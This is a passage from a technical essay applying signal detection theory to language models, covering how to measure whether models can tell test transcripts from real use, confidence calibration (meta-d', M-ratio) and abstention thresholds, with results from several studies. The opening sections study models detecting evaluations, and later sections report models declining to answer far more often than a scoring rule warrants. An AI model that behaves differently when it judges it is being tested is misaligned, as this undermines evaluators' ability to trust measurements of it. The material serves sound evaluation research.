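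Stating payoffs in the prompt provides a further check. Telling the model that half of the transcripts are tests and that a false alarm loses 7/3 as many points as a miss should put the best threshold in the same place as telling it that 30% are tests. If both statements produce similar rates, the threshold has probably moved for the expected reason. If they don't, the model may be reacting to the wording. A payoff that appears only in a prompt is another instruction, since nothing happens to the model when it loses points. Using the payoffs as rewards during training would make them real but could also change the model's sensitivity, as training on correct answers did in FLIPACT.

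Half of the questions should ask whether the transcript is a test and half whether it is real use. Suppose a model's c for reporting a test is +0.8 with the first wording and −0.2 with the second. Its threshold is then the average, +0.3, and its bias toward answering "no" is half the difference, 0.5. Researchers should also compare d' between the wordings, because this calculation assumes that d' is the same for both.

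The experiment needs a large sample because it tests the prediction that d' will not change. With 300 tests and 300 real sessions, the difference in d' between the 30% and 70% conditions would have a margin of error of about 0.35, treating the two sets of answers as independent. To establish that d' had changed by less than 0.2, researchers would need about 900 tests and 900 real sessions, even if the true change were zero. Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created 50 sessions, far fewer than this would require.

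Unprompted remarks are harder to study this way, because telling a model how common tests are raises the subject it is supposed to bring up unasked. Researchers could state the share of sessions that are tests in the instructions for every session, real and simulated, and vary only the number. The remarks would no longer be wholly spontaneous, but every condition would mention testing in the same way, so the mention couldn't explain a difference between conditions.

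## Confidence ratings and whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones

A model that labels a transcript "test" or "real use" can also rate its confidence in that label. The label is a Type 1 judgement about the transcript, while the confidence rating is a Type 2 judgement about whether the label is right.

When signal detection theory is applied to Type 2 judgements, right answers take the place of tests and wrong answers take the place of deployment cases. The Type 2 hit rate is the share of right answers that the model gives with high confidence, and the Type 2 false-alarm rate is the same share for wrong answers. Each possible cut-off for "high" gives one point on a Type 2 ROC curve. The area under that curve, the Type 2 AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one.

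### Three complaints in one word

Someone who calls a model overconfident may mean that it gets too many answers wrong (low accuracy), that it sounds as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones (low Type 2 sensitivity), or that its confidence ratings are too high overall. These problems need different remedies.

The usual measure of confidence, expected calibration error (ECE), can't distinguish the last two. To calculate it, researchers group a model's answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting larger groups more. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

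| Model | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | ECE | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 90% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| F | 80% | 20% | 0.20 | 1 |

E's answers form one group, with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy. F's form two groups, each 20 points off, because the answers it rates at 80% are all right and those it rates at 20% are all wrong. A user could trust every answer that F rates at 80% and discard the rest, but E's ratings don't help in choosing between answers. If E had said 70% every time, its ECE would have been zero, but its ratings still wouldn't have helped. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses a similar pair of models to argue that ECE can give the better score to the wrong one.

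### Easier questions make ratings look better

The Type 2 AUROC separates E from F, but it also depends on how well the model does the task. An observer could say "test" when its evidence is above the midpoint and "real use" when it is below, and report the evidence's distance from the midpoint as its confidence. This observer would be ideal in the sense that its ratings use all the evidence behind its answers.

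Now draw one test and one deployment case at random. The test has the higher evidence value with probability Φ(d'/√2), which is the ordinary AUROC. This always happens if the observer is right about both cases and never happens if it is wrong about both. If it is right about only one, both values lie on the same side of the midpoint, and the test has the higher value exactly when the right answer is the more confident one. So if p is the observer's accuracy,

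AUROC = p² + 2p(1 − p) × Type 2 AUROC

Solving for the last term gives these values:

| d' | Accuracy | Type 2 AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Each of these observers uses all of its evidence. Their Type 2 AUROCs differ only because the third starts with better evidence, so comparing models on Type 2 AUROC partly repeats the comparison of their d'.

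### Fitting meta-d'

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-d' in 2012 to correct for this in tasks with two possible answers. Researchers first calculate d' and c from the answers alone. They then imagine an ideal observer with further thresholds on each side of the midpoint, which separate "sure" from "unsure". For any given d', the theory predicts how often this observer would be sure when right and when wrong. Meta-d' is the d' whose predictions best match the real ratings. Researchers let the rating thresholds vary during the fit but keep c/d' fixed at the value calculated from the real answers.

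Suppose a model has a d' of 2 and a c of 0, and says "sure" on 59% of its right answers. The table shows how often ideal observers would say "sure" on wrong answers if their thresholds also led them to say "sure" on 59% of right answers.

| d' of the ideal observer | Wrong answers rated "sure" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 1.5 | 24% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 2.5 | 7% |

If the model rates 36% of its wrong answers "sure", its meta-d' is 1, meaning its ratings are as good as those of an ideal observer with half the model's sensitivity. If it then rated answers "sure" more often, at 84% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones, its meta-d' would still be 1, because an ideal observer with a d' of 1 and a laxer rating threshold would produce those rates.

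The M-ratio is meta-d' divided by d', which is 0.5 here. A value of 1 means the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the evidence behind the answers allows. A lower value means the ratings reflect only part of that evidence.

A model that said "sure" on only 7% of its wrong answers would have an M-ratio of 1.25. A ratio above 1 is possible because the ratings may draw on something the answers did not. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, note that an observer can gather more information between answering and rating, as when someone notices a slip just after speaking. The answer may also have made poor use of the available evidence. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, a small model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions better than its yes-or-no margin did, so a rating that drew directly on the activations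 could have separated them better than the answer did. A ratio above 1 can also be an artefact of curves that aren't bell-shaped or equally wide.

### Three commercial models

Servajean and Servajean measured meta-d' on three tasks, each with two possible answers. The models decided whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each answer. Each model judged 20,000 sentences on the first task and 10,000 on each of the others.

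| Model | Task | d' | meta-d' | M-ratio | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sentiment | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Sentiment | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
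| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Sentiment | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios were clearly below 1. DeepSeek's M-ratio did not change significantly between the first task and the last, although its Type 2 AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.57, which on its own would suggest that it lost most of its ability to recognise its own mistakes. The last task was much harder for it, so it had less evidence to base its ratings on.

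The two measures can rank ratings differently. DeepSeek's ratings on sentiment have a higher Type 2 AUROC than Mistral's on speech or writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean attribute this to DeepSeek's higher d'.

That is probably less than half of the explanation. If both models had rated on a fine scale, the formula above would give Type 2 AUROCs of about 0.83 and 0.77 for their meta-d' values, a gap of 0.06, but the actual gap was 0.14. The models used all five ratings only on the sentiment task, and Mistral otherwise used essentially two. Coarse ratings produce ties, which lower the Type 2 AUROC but don't directly lower meta-d', because the fit accounts for where the rating thresholds are.

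The researchers also tested whether models shift their Type 1 criterion when the stakes change. They left out the confidence ratings and told the model in the prompt that one of the two answers was high-risk. GPT-5 avoided whichever answer they named. On the speech-or-writing task, its criterion c went from −1.21 to +1.00 when the high-risk label moved from one answer to the other. The other models usually shifted away from the high-risk answer too, but by less, and Mistral showed no significant shift in one of the two directions on that task.

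The theory predicts that d' stays the same, and d' changed clearly in only four of 27 comparisons. Three of the four involved GPT-5, whose d' on the missing-word task differed by as much as 41% between prompts. GPT-5 also had the most extreme thresholds, so unequal curve widths could explain some of these changes.

### An M-ratio result that did not survive

Cacioli studied open questions, where the model writes its own answer. He reused the 168,000 trials from his temperature experiment and added a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, bringing the total to 224,000. The models gave no confidence ratings. He again measured confidence by the average log-probability of the words in each answer.

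In July 2026 Cacioli withdrew a finding from the first version of the paper, which had reported that Mistral-7B-Instruct had the highest d' of the four models (1.60) and the lowest M-ratio (0.85). The finding had suggested that the most sensitive model was the worst at monitoring its own accuracy.

An open question doesn't offer two answers to choose between, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate from which to calculate a Type 1 d'. The first version instead treated right and wrong answers as the two classes and log-probability as the evidence, so d' and meta-d' both came from the same table of confidence and correctness. Because both estimated the same separation, their ratio, the M-ratio, would be near 1 whatever the model did. The remaining differences mostly reflected unequal curve widths, and the M-ratios ranked the models almost exactly as their z-ROC slopes did. Mistral had a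 high d' but the lowest accuracy of the four models, so its d' did not measure how much it knew.

The revised paper replaces the M-ratio with a measure from information theory. If a share p of a model's answers are right, the uncertainty about any one answer is the entropy

H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Cacioli calculates how much of this uncertainty disappears, on average, once one knows the model's confidence. F would score 1 on this measure and E would score 0, and adding ten points to all of either model's ratings would change nothing. These are the results for 5,000 trivia questions at a temperature of 1:

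| Model | Right answers | Type 2 AUROC | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 0.855 | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B base | 42.8% | 0.839 | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 0.831 | 28% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 0.747 | 14% |

Mistral now ranks first. Keeping only the half of its answers with the highest probability raises its accuracy by 28 points, from 43% to 71%. Doing the same for Gemma raises its accuracy by 17 points, from 60% to 77%, so Gemma gains less but is still more accurate.

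The order in the table could come entirely from the kinds of mistakes the models make, so it doesn't show that Mistral has better self-knowledge. Cacioli points out that a weaker model makes more crude mistakes, which tend to have low probability and are easy to pick out. A stronger model's remaining mistakes are mostly near misses, where confidence was reasonable. The new measure corrects for the share of mistakes but not for how subtle they are. The same explanation may apply to a finding cited in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), that long reasoning improved models' performance but made it harder for them to assess their own answers. If reasoning fixes the easy mistakes first, those left over will be harder to detect.

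The correction also changed the results by subject. By M-ratio, Mistral's weakest subject was arts and literature, at 0.68. By the new measure, arts and literature is the strongest subject for all four models, and Mistral's weakest is science and technology. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models (2026)* builds on the original differences between subjects and describes a procedure that finds a model's weakest subject and trains the model on that subject alone. The choice of measure would therefore determine which subject Mistral was trained on. Mistral may have no real weakest subject, since its scores range only from 29% to 34% and the science score is based on 634 questions. Gemma's range, from 7% in geography to 19% in arts and literature, is too wide to be chance.

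The first version also concluded that temperature mainly moves the Type 2 criterion, which is the overall level of confidence, and doesn't change the quality of the signal. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, meta-d' changed by less than 0.1 for Mistral and Gemma, but rose from 1.11 to 1.47 for the Llama base model. The revised paper still reports that the information in the confidence signal stays stable over this range while accuracy changes. This stability can't extend to a much wider range, because AUROC rose with temperature in Cacioli's earlier experiment, which went from 0.1 to 2.

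These objections to meta-d' don't apply when there are two possible answers, as when a model says whether a transcript is a test. Researchers can also create two-answer tasks from other ones. Liu and colleagues describe a study that turned multiple-choice questions into two-way choices before comparing confidence with task ability.

### What the rating scale changes

Researchers usually ask models to rate their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested whether the choice of scale matters. They had six models answer about 3,100 questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA and rate their confidence in each answer, then repeated this with a dozen other scales.

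On the usual scale, each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible ratings, and its three most common ratings made up 78 to 92% of all the ratings it gave. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and 85% of the answers it rated 95 were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers 100, and 79% of those were right.

Bunched ratings make ECE unstable, because a small change in how researchers group them can move a large share of the answers to a different group. Regrouping the same answers and ratings changed GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU from 0.082 with ten groups to 0.102 with twenty. It also changed LLaMA-4-Maverick's ECE from 0.115 when the groups covered equal ranges of confidence to 0.078 when they held equal numbers of answers.

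Ratings still clustered on round numbers when the scale was unusual. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, between 58% and 68% of ratings were multiples of five, although only 7 of the 36 allowed numbers are. Qwen3-30B gave 21% of its ratings well outside the allowed range.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. Averaged over seven models, meta-d' was 1.34 on a scale from 0 to 5, 1.59 from 0 to 20 and 1.51 from 0 to 100. The M-ratio rose from 0.76 on the usual scale to 0.82 on the recommended one. Each step on the scale from 0 to 20 equals five points on the scale from 0 to 100, so a model that already rates in multiples of five loses no precision by using it. GPT-5.2 also spread its ratings on MMLU more widely, the equivalent of using about seven values equally often instead of about three.

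The M-ratios in this study have the same flaw as the ones Cacioli withdrew. Dai and Wang calculate d' from how often right and wrong answers exceed a confidence threshold, so it comes from the same ratings as meta-d'. Dividing each model's meta-d' by its M-ratio gives a d' between 1.9 and 2.0 for all six models, although their accuracy ranged from 68 to 81%. If d' measured task ability, it would vary more across the models.

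The M-ratio's denominator, d', also changes with the rating scale. For LLaMA-4-Scout, switching to the recommended scale raised meta-d' only from 1.52 to 1.55, but the M-ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.83. Most of that increase must have come from a fall in d', from about 2.0 to about 1.9, even though the model's accuracy had hardly changed.

That leaves the change in meta-d', which this study calculates as z of the Type 2 hit rate minus z of the Type 2 false-alarm rate. It still describes how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones at a particular cut-off. For GPT-5.2, the new scale raised meta-d' by 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.14). The improvement is real but small, and it may depend on the cut-off. The researchers converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1 and used cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95. On the usual scale, GPT-5.2 gave many ratings of 95, which are above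 the 0.9 cut-off but not above the 0.95 one.

The same arithmetic complicates their result for a scale from 60 to 100, on which GPT-5.2's meta-d' fell from 1.84 to 1.38. A rating of 95 on that scale converts to 0.875, which is below both cut-offs. If a model ignored the new scale and gave the same ratings as before, those ratings would be counted differently, and its meta-d' could change for that reason alone. Comparing the Type 2 AUROC, which needs no cut-off, on each scale would avoid the problem.

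### Stated ratings and token probabilities

Cacioli prefers log-probabilities to stated ratings because log-probabilities are continuous, so they don't bunch at a few values. They are also available for every answer without asking the model a further question, which could itself affect what the model does.

But a log-probability measures how likely the model was to produce those particular words. If a model is certain of a fact but could express it equally well in four ways, each wording gets about a quarter of the probability, and the model looks less confident than it would about a fact with only one natural wording. Cacioli calls the log-probability a measure of fluency and doesn't claim that it is the model's judgement of itself. It did track accuracy. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered trivia questions, 18% of its answers were right in the quarter with the lowest log-probabilities, compared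 with 93% in the quarter with the highest.

A stated rating answers a separate question, so it can reflect things that the wording of the first answer does not. It is also what a user sees, and many commercial models don't make their probabilities available. Servajean and Servajean chose stated ratings partly because the models they tested are conversational, and they caution that stated ratings and probabilities need not agree.

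None of the three studies collected both margins and stated ratings for the same answers, so they can't show which better separates right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli's AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 and the 0.74 to 0.88 that Dai and Wang found with stated ratings come from different models and questions. To compare the two measures directly, researchers could have one model answer two-choice questions, record the margin between the two answers, and then ask for a rating. With open models, they could also average all the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability, which would give a graded score even if the model nearly always wrote 90 or 95.

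### Fitting a curve to two ratings

Researchers can still use meta-d' when a model's confidence ratings bunch together, because the method doesn't require any particular spacing between the rating thresholds. A model that uses only 4 and 5 on a five-point scale has one useful threshold on each side of the decision criterion.

Having only two ratings in use does make the method's assumptions hard to check. With five ratings, the fit has nine unknowns (meta-d' and four rating thresholds on each side) and 16 independent proportions to match, so it is likely to be visibly poor if the evidence isn't bell-shaped. With two ratings, there are three unknowns and four proportions, so almost any data will fit well. The estimate also becomes less precise. Mistral's M-ratio on the missing-word task has a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.81, even with 10,000 sentences. Servajean and Servajean also acknowledge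 that researchers working with people have recently disputed that the M-ratio fully removes the effects of d' and of the general level of confidence, as it is supposed to.

A more basic assumption is that ratings depend only on the evidence. A model that writes "95" largely because that number is common in its training data breaks this assumption. Suppose an ideal observer with a d' of 2 says "sure" on 59% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones, as in the table above. If it also says "sure" out of habit on a random third of its answers, the rates become 73% and 43%. Its meta-d' falls to about 1.4 and its M-ratio to 0.7, which is close to DeepSeek's on all three tasks. An M-ratio of 0.7 may therefore mean that a model has poor access to the evidence behind its answers, or full access and a habit of writing high round numbers.

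Researchers could test for a habit of this kind by showing the model the same question and answer many times, at a temperature above zero, and averaging the ratings. Random additions of "sure" would average out, and meta-d' would rise towards d'. If meta-d' didn't rise, either the ratings would lack the evidence, or the habit would be tied to particular questions and repeat every time.

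## Declining to answer as a threshold on uncertainty

A model that abstains, by answering "I don't know", is reporting uncertainty, much as a model that says "this looks like a test" is reporting suspicion. In the simplest account, the model answers only if its confidence in its best answer exceeds a threshold. A model that abstains often may therefore know little, or it may know plenty and have a high threshold. Meta-d' does not measure where the threshold is, but the threshold determines which answers a user sees when a model can abstain.

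### The best threshold under a scoring rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining earns 0. If the answer is right with probability p, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average. This is better than abstaining when

p > k/(1 + k)

If k is 3, the threshold is 0.75, where the points from three right answers offset the penalty for one wrong one. The threshold is 0.5 if k is 1 and 0.9 if k is 9. If k is 0, as on benchmarks that count only right answers, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. The formula has no term for how many questions the model knows because the probability p already accounts for that.

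Adam Kalai and colleagues have proposed stating a threshold t in the prompt and awarding t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the rule above, with k = t/(1 − t). The conversion is easy to get wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) notes that an early version of the proposal told models to answer only if they were more than 75% confident but set the penalty at 2 points, which makes answering worthwhile above 67% confidence.

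Models E and F from the previous section each got 70 of 100 questions right. With k = 3 and a threshold of 75%, E answers everything, because it is always 90% confident, and scores 70 − 90 = −20. F answers only the 70 questions it has right and scores +70. If F's threshold were 10%, it would also answer everything and score −20. Raising the threshold to 75% would then gain F 90 points, but E could do no better than zero at any threshold, because it would answer either every question or none. The same bad score can come from a misplaced threshold or from confidence that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

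### Recovering a threshold that nobody stated

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' confidence predicts when they abstain. In the first of four phases, models answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, rescaled on separate questions to match the share of right answers. In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option to abstain.

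GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in the first phase and abstained on 56.6% of them in the second. The researchers fitted a logistic curve that predicts abstention from first-phase confidence. The confidence at which the curve crosses 50% is the implicit threshold, which came to about 77% for GPT-4o. The curve is roughly

P(abstain) = σ((77 − C)/20)

where C is confidence in percent. The 20 describes how gradual the change is. At a confidence of 57%, GPT-4o would still answer 27% of the time, and at 97% it would still abstain 27% of the time.

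By the formula above, GPT-4o's threshold of 77% would be best if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 3.3 points. Gemma 3 27B's threshold of about 38% corresponds to a penalty of 0.6 points. These figures are uncertain. GPT-4o's 77% comes from a fit that also includes the difficulty of each question, and the published coefficients for confidence alone put the threshold at 56%. Difficulty had little effect in the fit that included it, so adding it shouldn't have moved the threshold by about 20 percentage points.

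A model might abstain on questions that look hard, whatever its confidence in its answer, so the researchers controlled for difficulty. They had GPT-4o answer each question 20 times with the options shuffled, and used the share of correct answers to measure how easy the question was. They also controlled for the question's topic and how closely it matched Wikipedia articles. With all of these in the regression, the effect of confidence on GPT-4o's abstention was about ten times as large as that of any other predictor. But confidence alone predicted individual abstentions only weakly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 is a perfect fit.

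The prompt may explain some of the remaining variation. Every question had a correct option, but the prompt said that some might not and told the model to choose 5 if it saw no clearly correct answer. Choosing 5 could therefore mean "none of these is right" or "I am not sure".

### Changing the confidence or the threshold

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma's activations along a direction built from 50 questions it had answered correctly. On 25 of them it had strongly favored an answer over abstaining, and on the other 25 only slightly. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 other questions. Steering one way raised that rate to 66.5%, and steering the other way lowered it to 7.0%.

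Steering clearly controls abstention, but it is harder to show that it does so by changing confidence. If steering adds ten points of confidence on every question, the model answers the same questions it would answer with a threshold ten points lower. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the real options, and 26% to a change in the decision rule. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained whenever the abstention option was more probable than the best real option. Attributing 67% of the effect to a shift between those options therefore comes close to restating that steering changed how often the model abstained.

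In the fourth phase, the prompt told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. When its confidence was C percent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 1.8 × C − 98. If it had followed the instruction exactly, that threshold would have been C. At 80% confidence, the threshold was only 46%, and below about 54% confidence GPT-4o would usually abstain even with a threshold of zero. Gemma hardly abstained with the same prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best.

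In a separate step after the first phase, the models also rated their confidence in words. These ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the option probabilities did, but they improved the prediction of abstention in all four models. Abstention therefore depends partly on something the option probabilities miss, though not necessarily something more accurate.

### Open models that abstain without following the rule

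Moon tested whether smaller open models follow Kalai and colleagues' rule. The main set contained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each saved at three stages of training, for a total of twelve checkpoints. The checkpoints answered short factual questions under different values of t. Some prompts added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

| Average abstention of the 12 checkpoints | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
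|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule and added line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line changed abstention by about 70 points. Changing the threshold had little effect, and without the line it moved abstention slightly in the wrong direction. At 93%, abstention has little room to rise, but in four other models that abstained on 38 to 66% of questions with the line, it rose by at most 3.4 points. Researchers who used only the added line and t = 0.9 would find 92% abstention and might conclude that the models were obeying a strict rule.

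Checking individual decisions is a stricter test. If a model's confidence in an answer is fixed, raising the threshold can turn an answer into an abstention but never the reverse. Without the added line, 13.5% of questions broke this pattern on average, and 40.1% did for one checkpoint. Moon acknowledges that stating the threshold might change a model's confidence, and that random variation could also cause reversals.

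The problem might have been that the models had no usable estimate of p, so Moon showed them their own answer with a stated probability that it was right and asked whether to give it or abstain. The twelve checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a measure where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, but raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention on real questions by only 3.4 points.

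These results are compatible with GPT-4o's partial response to instructed thresholds, because the models, prompts and types of question all differ. According to Moon, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested also abstained more as the threshold t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if they had never answered.

### What counts as abstaining

The models in Moon's study wrote free-form replies, so a grader had to sort them into right, wrong and abstained. The main grader was a language model, and the alternative was a fixed rule that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. Without the added line, 12.7% of replies were abstentions with such a phrase in the first sentence, and another 7.7% were abstentions without one there. For three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions lacked such a phrase in the first sentence,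 so the fixed rule found almost none of them.

The finding that models ignore the threshold held with both graders, but the finding on whether abstention follows stated confidence depended on the grader. With the language model as grader, checkpoints answered 6.2 points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. With the fixed rule, they answered 3.2 points less often. The language model is the more trustworthy grader, since it agreed with checked labels on 97.1% of a random sample, compared with 83.8% for the rule. But an effect this small can easily depend on how a study counts abstentions.

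### An extra option called "Cerulean"

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, changed only the list of allowed answers. Three commercial models judged whether conclusions were true or false given a set of premises. When the researchers added "Unknown" as an option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions, although every question had a definite answer. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed this rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The extra option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

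Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions the models had declined to answer. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that this abstention is a bias, not an inability to answer. Whether it is a mistake depends on the scoring rule. At 66% accuracy, answering is better than abstaining only if the penalty for a wrong answer, k, is below about 1.9 points. The models should therefore have answered these questions when k = 1, but they were right, on average, to decline when k = 3.

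The abstentions were also selective. Without the "Unknown" option, the models got 79% of the questions right. With it, they answered 65.5% of the questions and got 91% of those right. They also chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of a separate set of questions where the premises didn't determine the answer. Treating those questions as the signal gives a d' of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.3, so the models discriminated fairly well but chose "Unknown" too readily.

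In these logic problems, "Unknown" can be a claim that the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion, rather than an admission of ignorance. When asked why they had abstained, the models almost always gave this kind of reason. Removing the option then gives the model new information, namely that the premises do settle the question. Some of what looks like a low threshold for abstaining may therefore be ordinary mistakes in logic.

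### Accuracy at equal coverage

Researchers can't separate the threshold from the confidence signal using a single abstention rate, but they can by plotting a curve. They rank a model's answers by confidence, keep the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, and plot the accuracy of the kept answers against the share kept, called coverage. The threshold determines the model's position on the curve, while the signal determines how steeply accuracy rises as coverage falls. The curve is flat if confidence carries no information about accuracy.

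Researchers should compare two models at the same coverage, since nearly any model looks accurate if it answers only its easiest questions. Even then, a model that knows more will be more accurate. To compare only the confidence signals, they should apply both signals to the same set of answers.

Moon did this for abstention with the added line. At t = 0.5, the checkpoints answered only 7% of the questions. When they weren't allowed to abstain, they got 85% of those same questions right. Moon then selected the same number of answers by P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct when asked in a fresh conversation. Of those answers, 89% were right, a difference that could be due to chance. So the models chose which questions to answer about as well as the best available signal would have, and their main fault was answering far too few. Applying a threshold of 0.5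 to recalibrated P(True) outside the model raised coverage to 46%, with 71% of the answers right.

The curve for steered Gemma is nearly flat. Accuracy was 59.2% when it answered 33.5% of the questions and 53.7% when it answered 93%, so no threshold along this range would have made its answers reliable.

GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions, but this raised its accuracy only from 63.7% to 69.1%. On a different set of questions, its confidence had distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If the AUROC were the same here, keeping the same share of answers by confidence alone would give an accuracy of about 94% under the equal-width model. GPT-4o's gradual threshold let through many doubtful answers, which would explain some of the shortfall. The AUROC may also be too high, because the paper reports 0.81 for Gemma in one analysis and 0.62 in another.

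### What a better threshold can repair

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) improved the threshold and the signal separately. Qwen3-14B answered 2,000 trivia questions, and a filter released an answer only if the estimated probability that it was right exceeded a threshold t, set at 0.65 or 0.85. Right answers earned 1 − t, wrong ones lost t, and withheld ones scored 0. The table averages results across the two thresholds.

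| Filter | AUROC | Answered | Wrong among answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) as it stands | 0.78 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| P(True), recalibrated | 0.78 | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Separately trained scorer | 0.85 | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

Recalibration converts the model's overconfident probabilities into realistic ones without changing their order, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold. That was enough to turn a loss into a gain. But when the required probability was 0.85, the recalibrated filter released only two of the 2,000 answers, while the trained scorer released 20.9%. The recalibrated filter's signal could rarely identify answers that were 85% likely to be right, whatever the threshold. At 0.65, both filters released about 40% of the answers, but the trained scorer's better signal reduced the share of released answers that were wrong from 23.0% to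 16.2%.

A threshold that works on one set of questions may be wrong for another. On a different dataset, NQ-Open, the trained scorer still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79. But only 54% of the answers it rated above 65% were right, and its average score was slightly below zero. Automatic grading had marked some acceptable answers wrong, so the true score may be closer to zero. Moon found the same problem when a threshold calibrated on TriviaQA was applied to PopQA, which covers less popular subjects.

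Training a model to apply the threshold itself has had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples of answering and abstaining at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a laxer threshold that it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less as t rose. But both versions had learned to abstain in response to a particular prompt, and when an unrelated instruction to keep the reply short was added, they answered about 93% of questions at t = 0.75.

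Even a well-placed threshold leaves most of the possible gain out of reach. These are the average gains over always abstaining for Moon's twelve checkpoints at t = 0.5:

| Policy | Gain per question |
|---|---|
| The model's own decisions, with the added line | 0.025 |
| External threshold on recalibrated P(True) | 0.092 |
| Answering exactly the questions it has right | 0.237 |
| Knowing every answer | 0.500 |

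Most of the increase from 0.025 to 0.092 comes from a better threshold, since P(True) had no clear advantage at equal coverage. Reaching 0.237 would require a confidence signal that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. Going beyond 0.237 would require more knowledge, because the checkpoints got only 47% of these questions right when they had to answer.

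## Where the methods of human psychophysics fit language models badly

Psychophysicists, who study how people's judgements depend on physical stimuli, developed d' and c for listeners and viewers who sit through hundreds of trials. In these experiments, the observer is clearly the person taking part. Their answers vary a little by chance, each trial adds new information, and they usually have no reason to hide what they heard or saw. Each of these conditions can fail with a language model, and each failure changes what d' and c mean.

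### What counts as the observer

A language model's answers depend on its weights, the numbers set by training, and also on the prompt, the temperature and often a system prompt with general instructions. Researchers can treat the weights as the observer and the rest as experimental conditions, or they can treat the whole combination as the observer. Either choice is defensible, but a d' or c measured with one combination describes only that combination until someone tests others.

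Further training can turn a model into a different observer. When Cacioli compared Llama-3-8B with and without instruction tuning on trivia questions, sensitivity (d_a) was almost the same (1.39 and 1.45), but the criterion (c) differed by 0.48. He concludes that tuning mainly changed how the model responds. The AUROCs in that paper, 0.77 and 0.84, suggest some loss of sensitivity as well, although his later analysis of the same trials gives 0.83 and 0.84.

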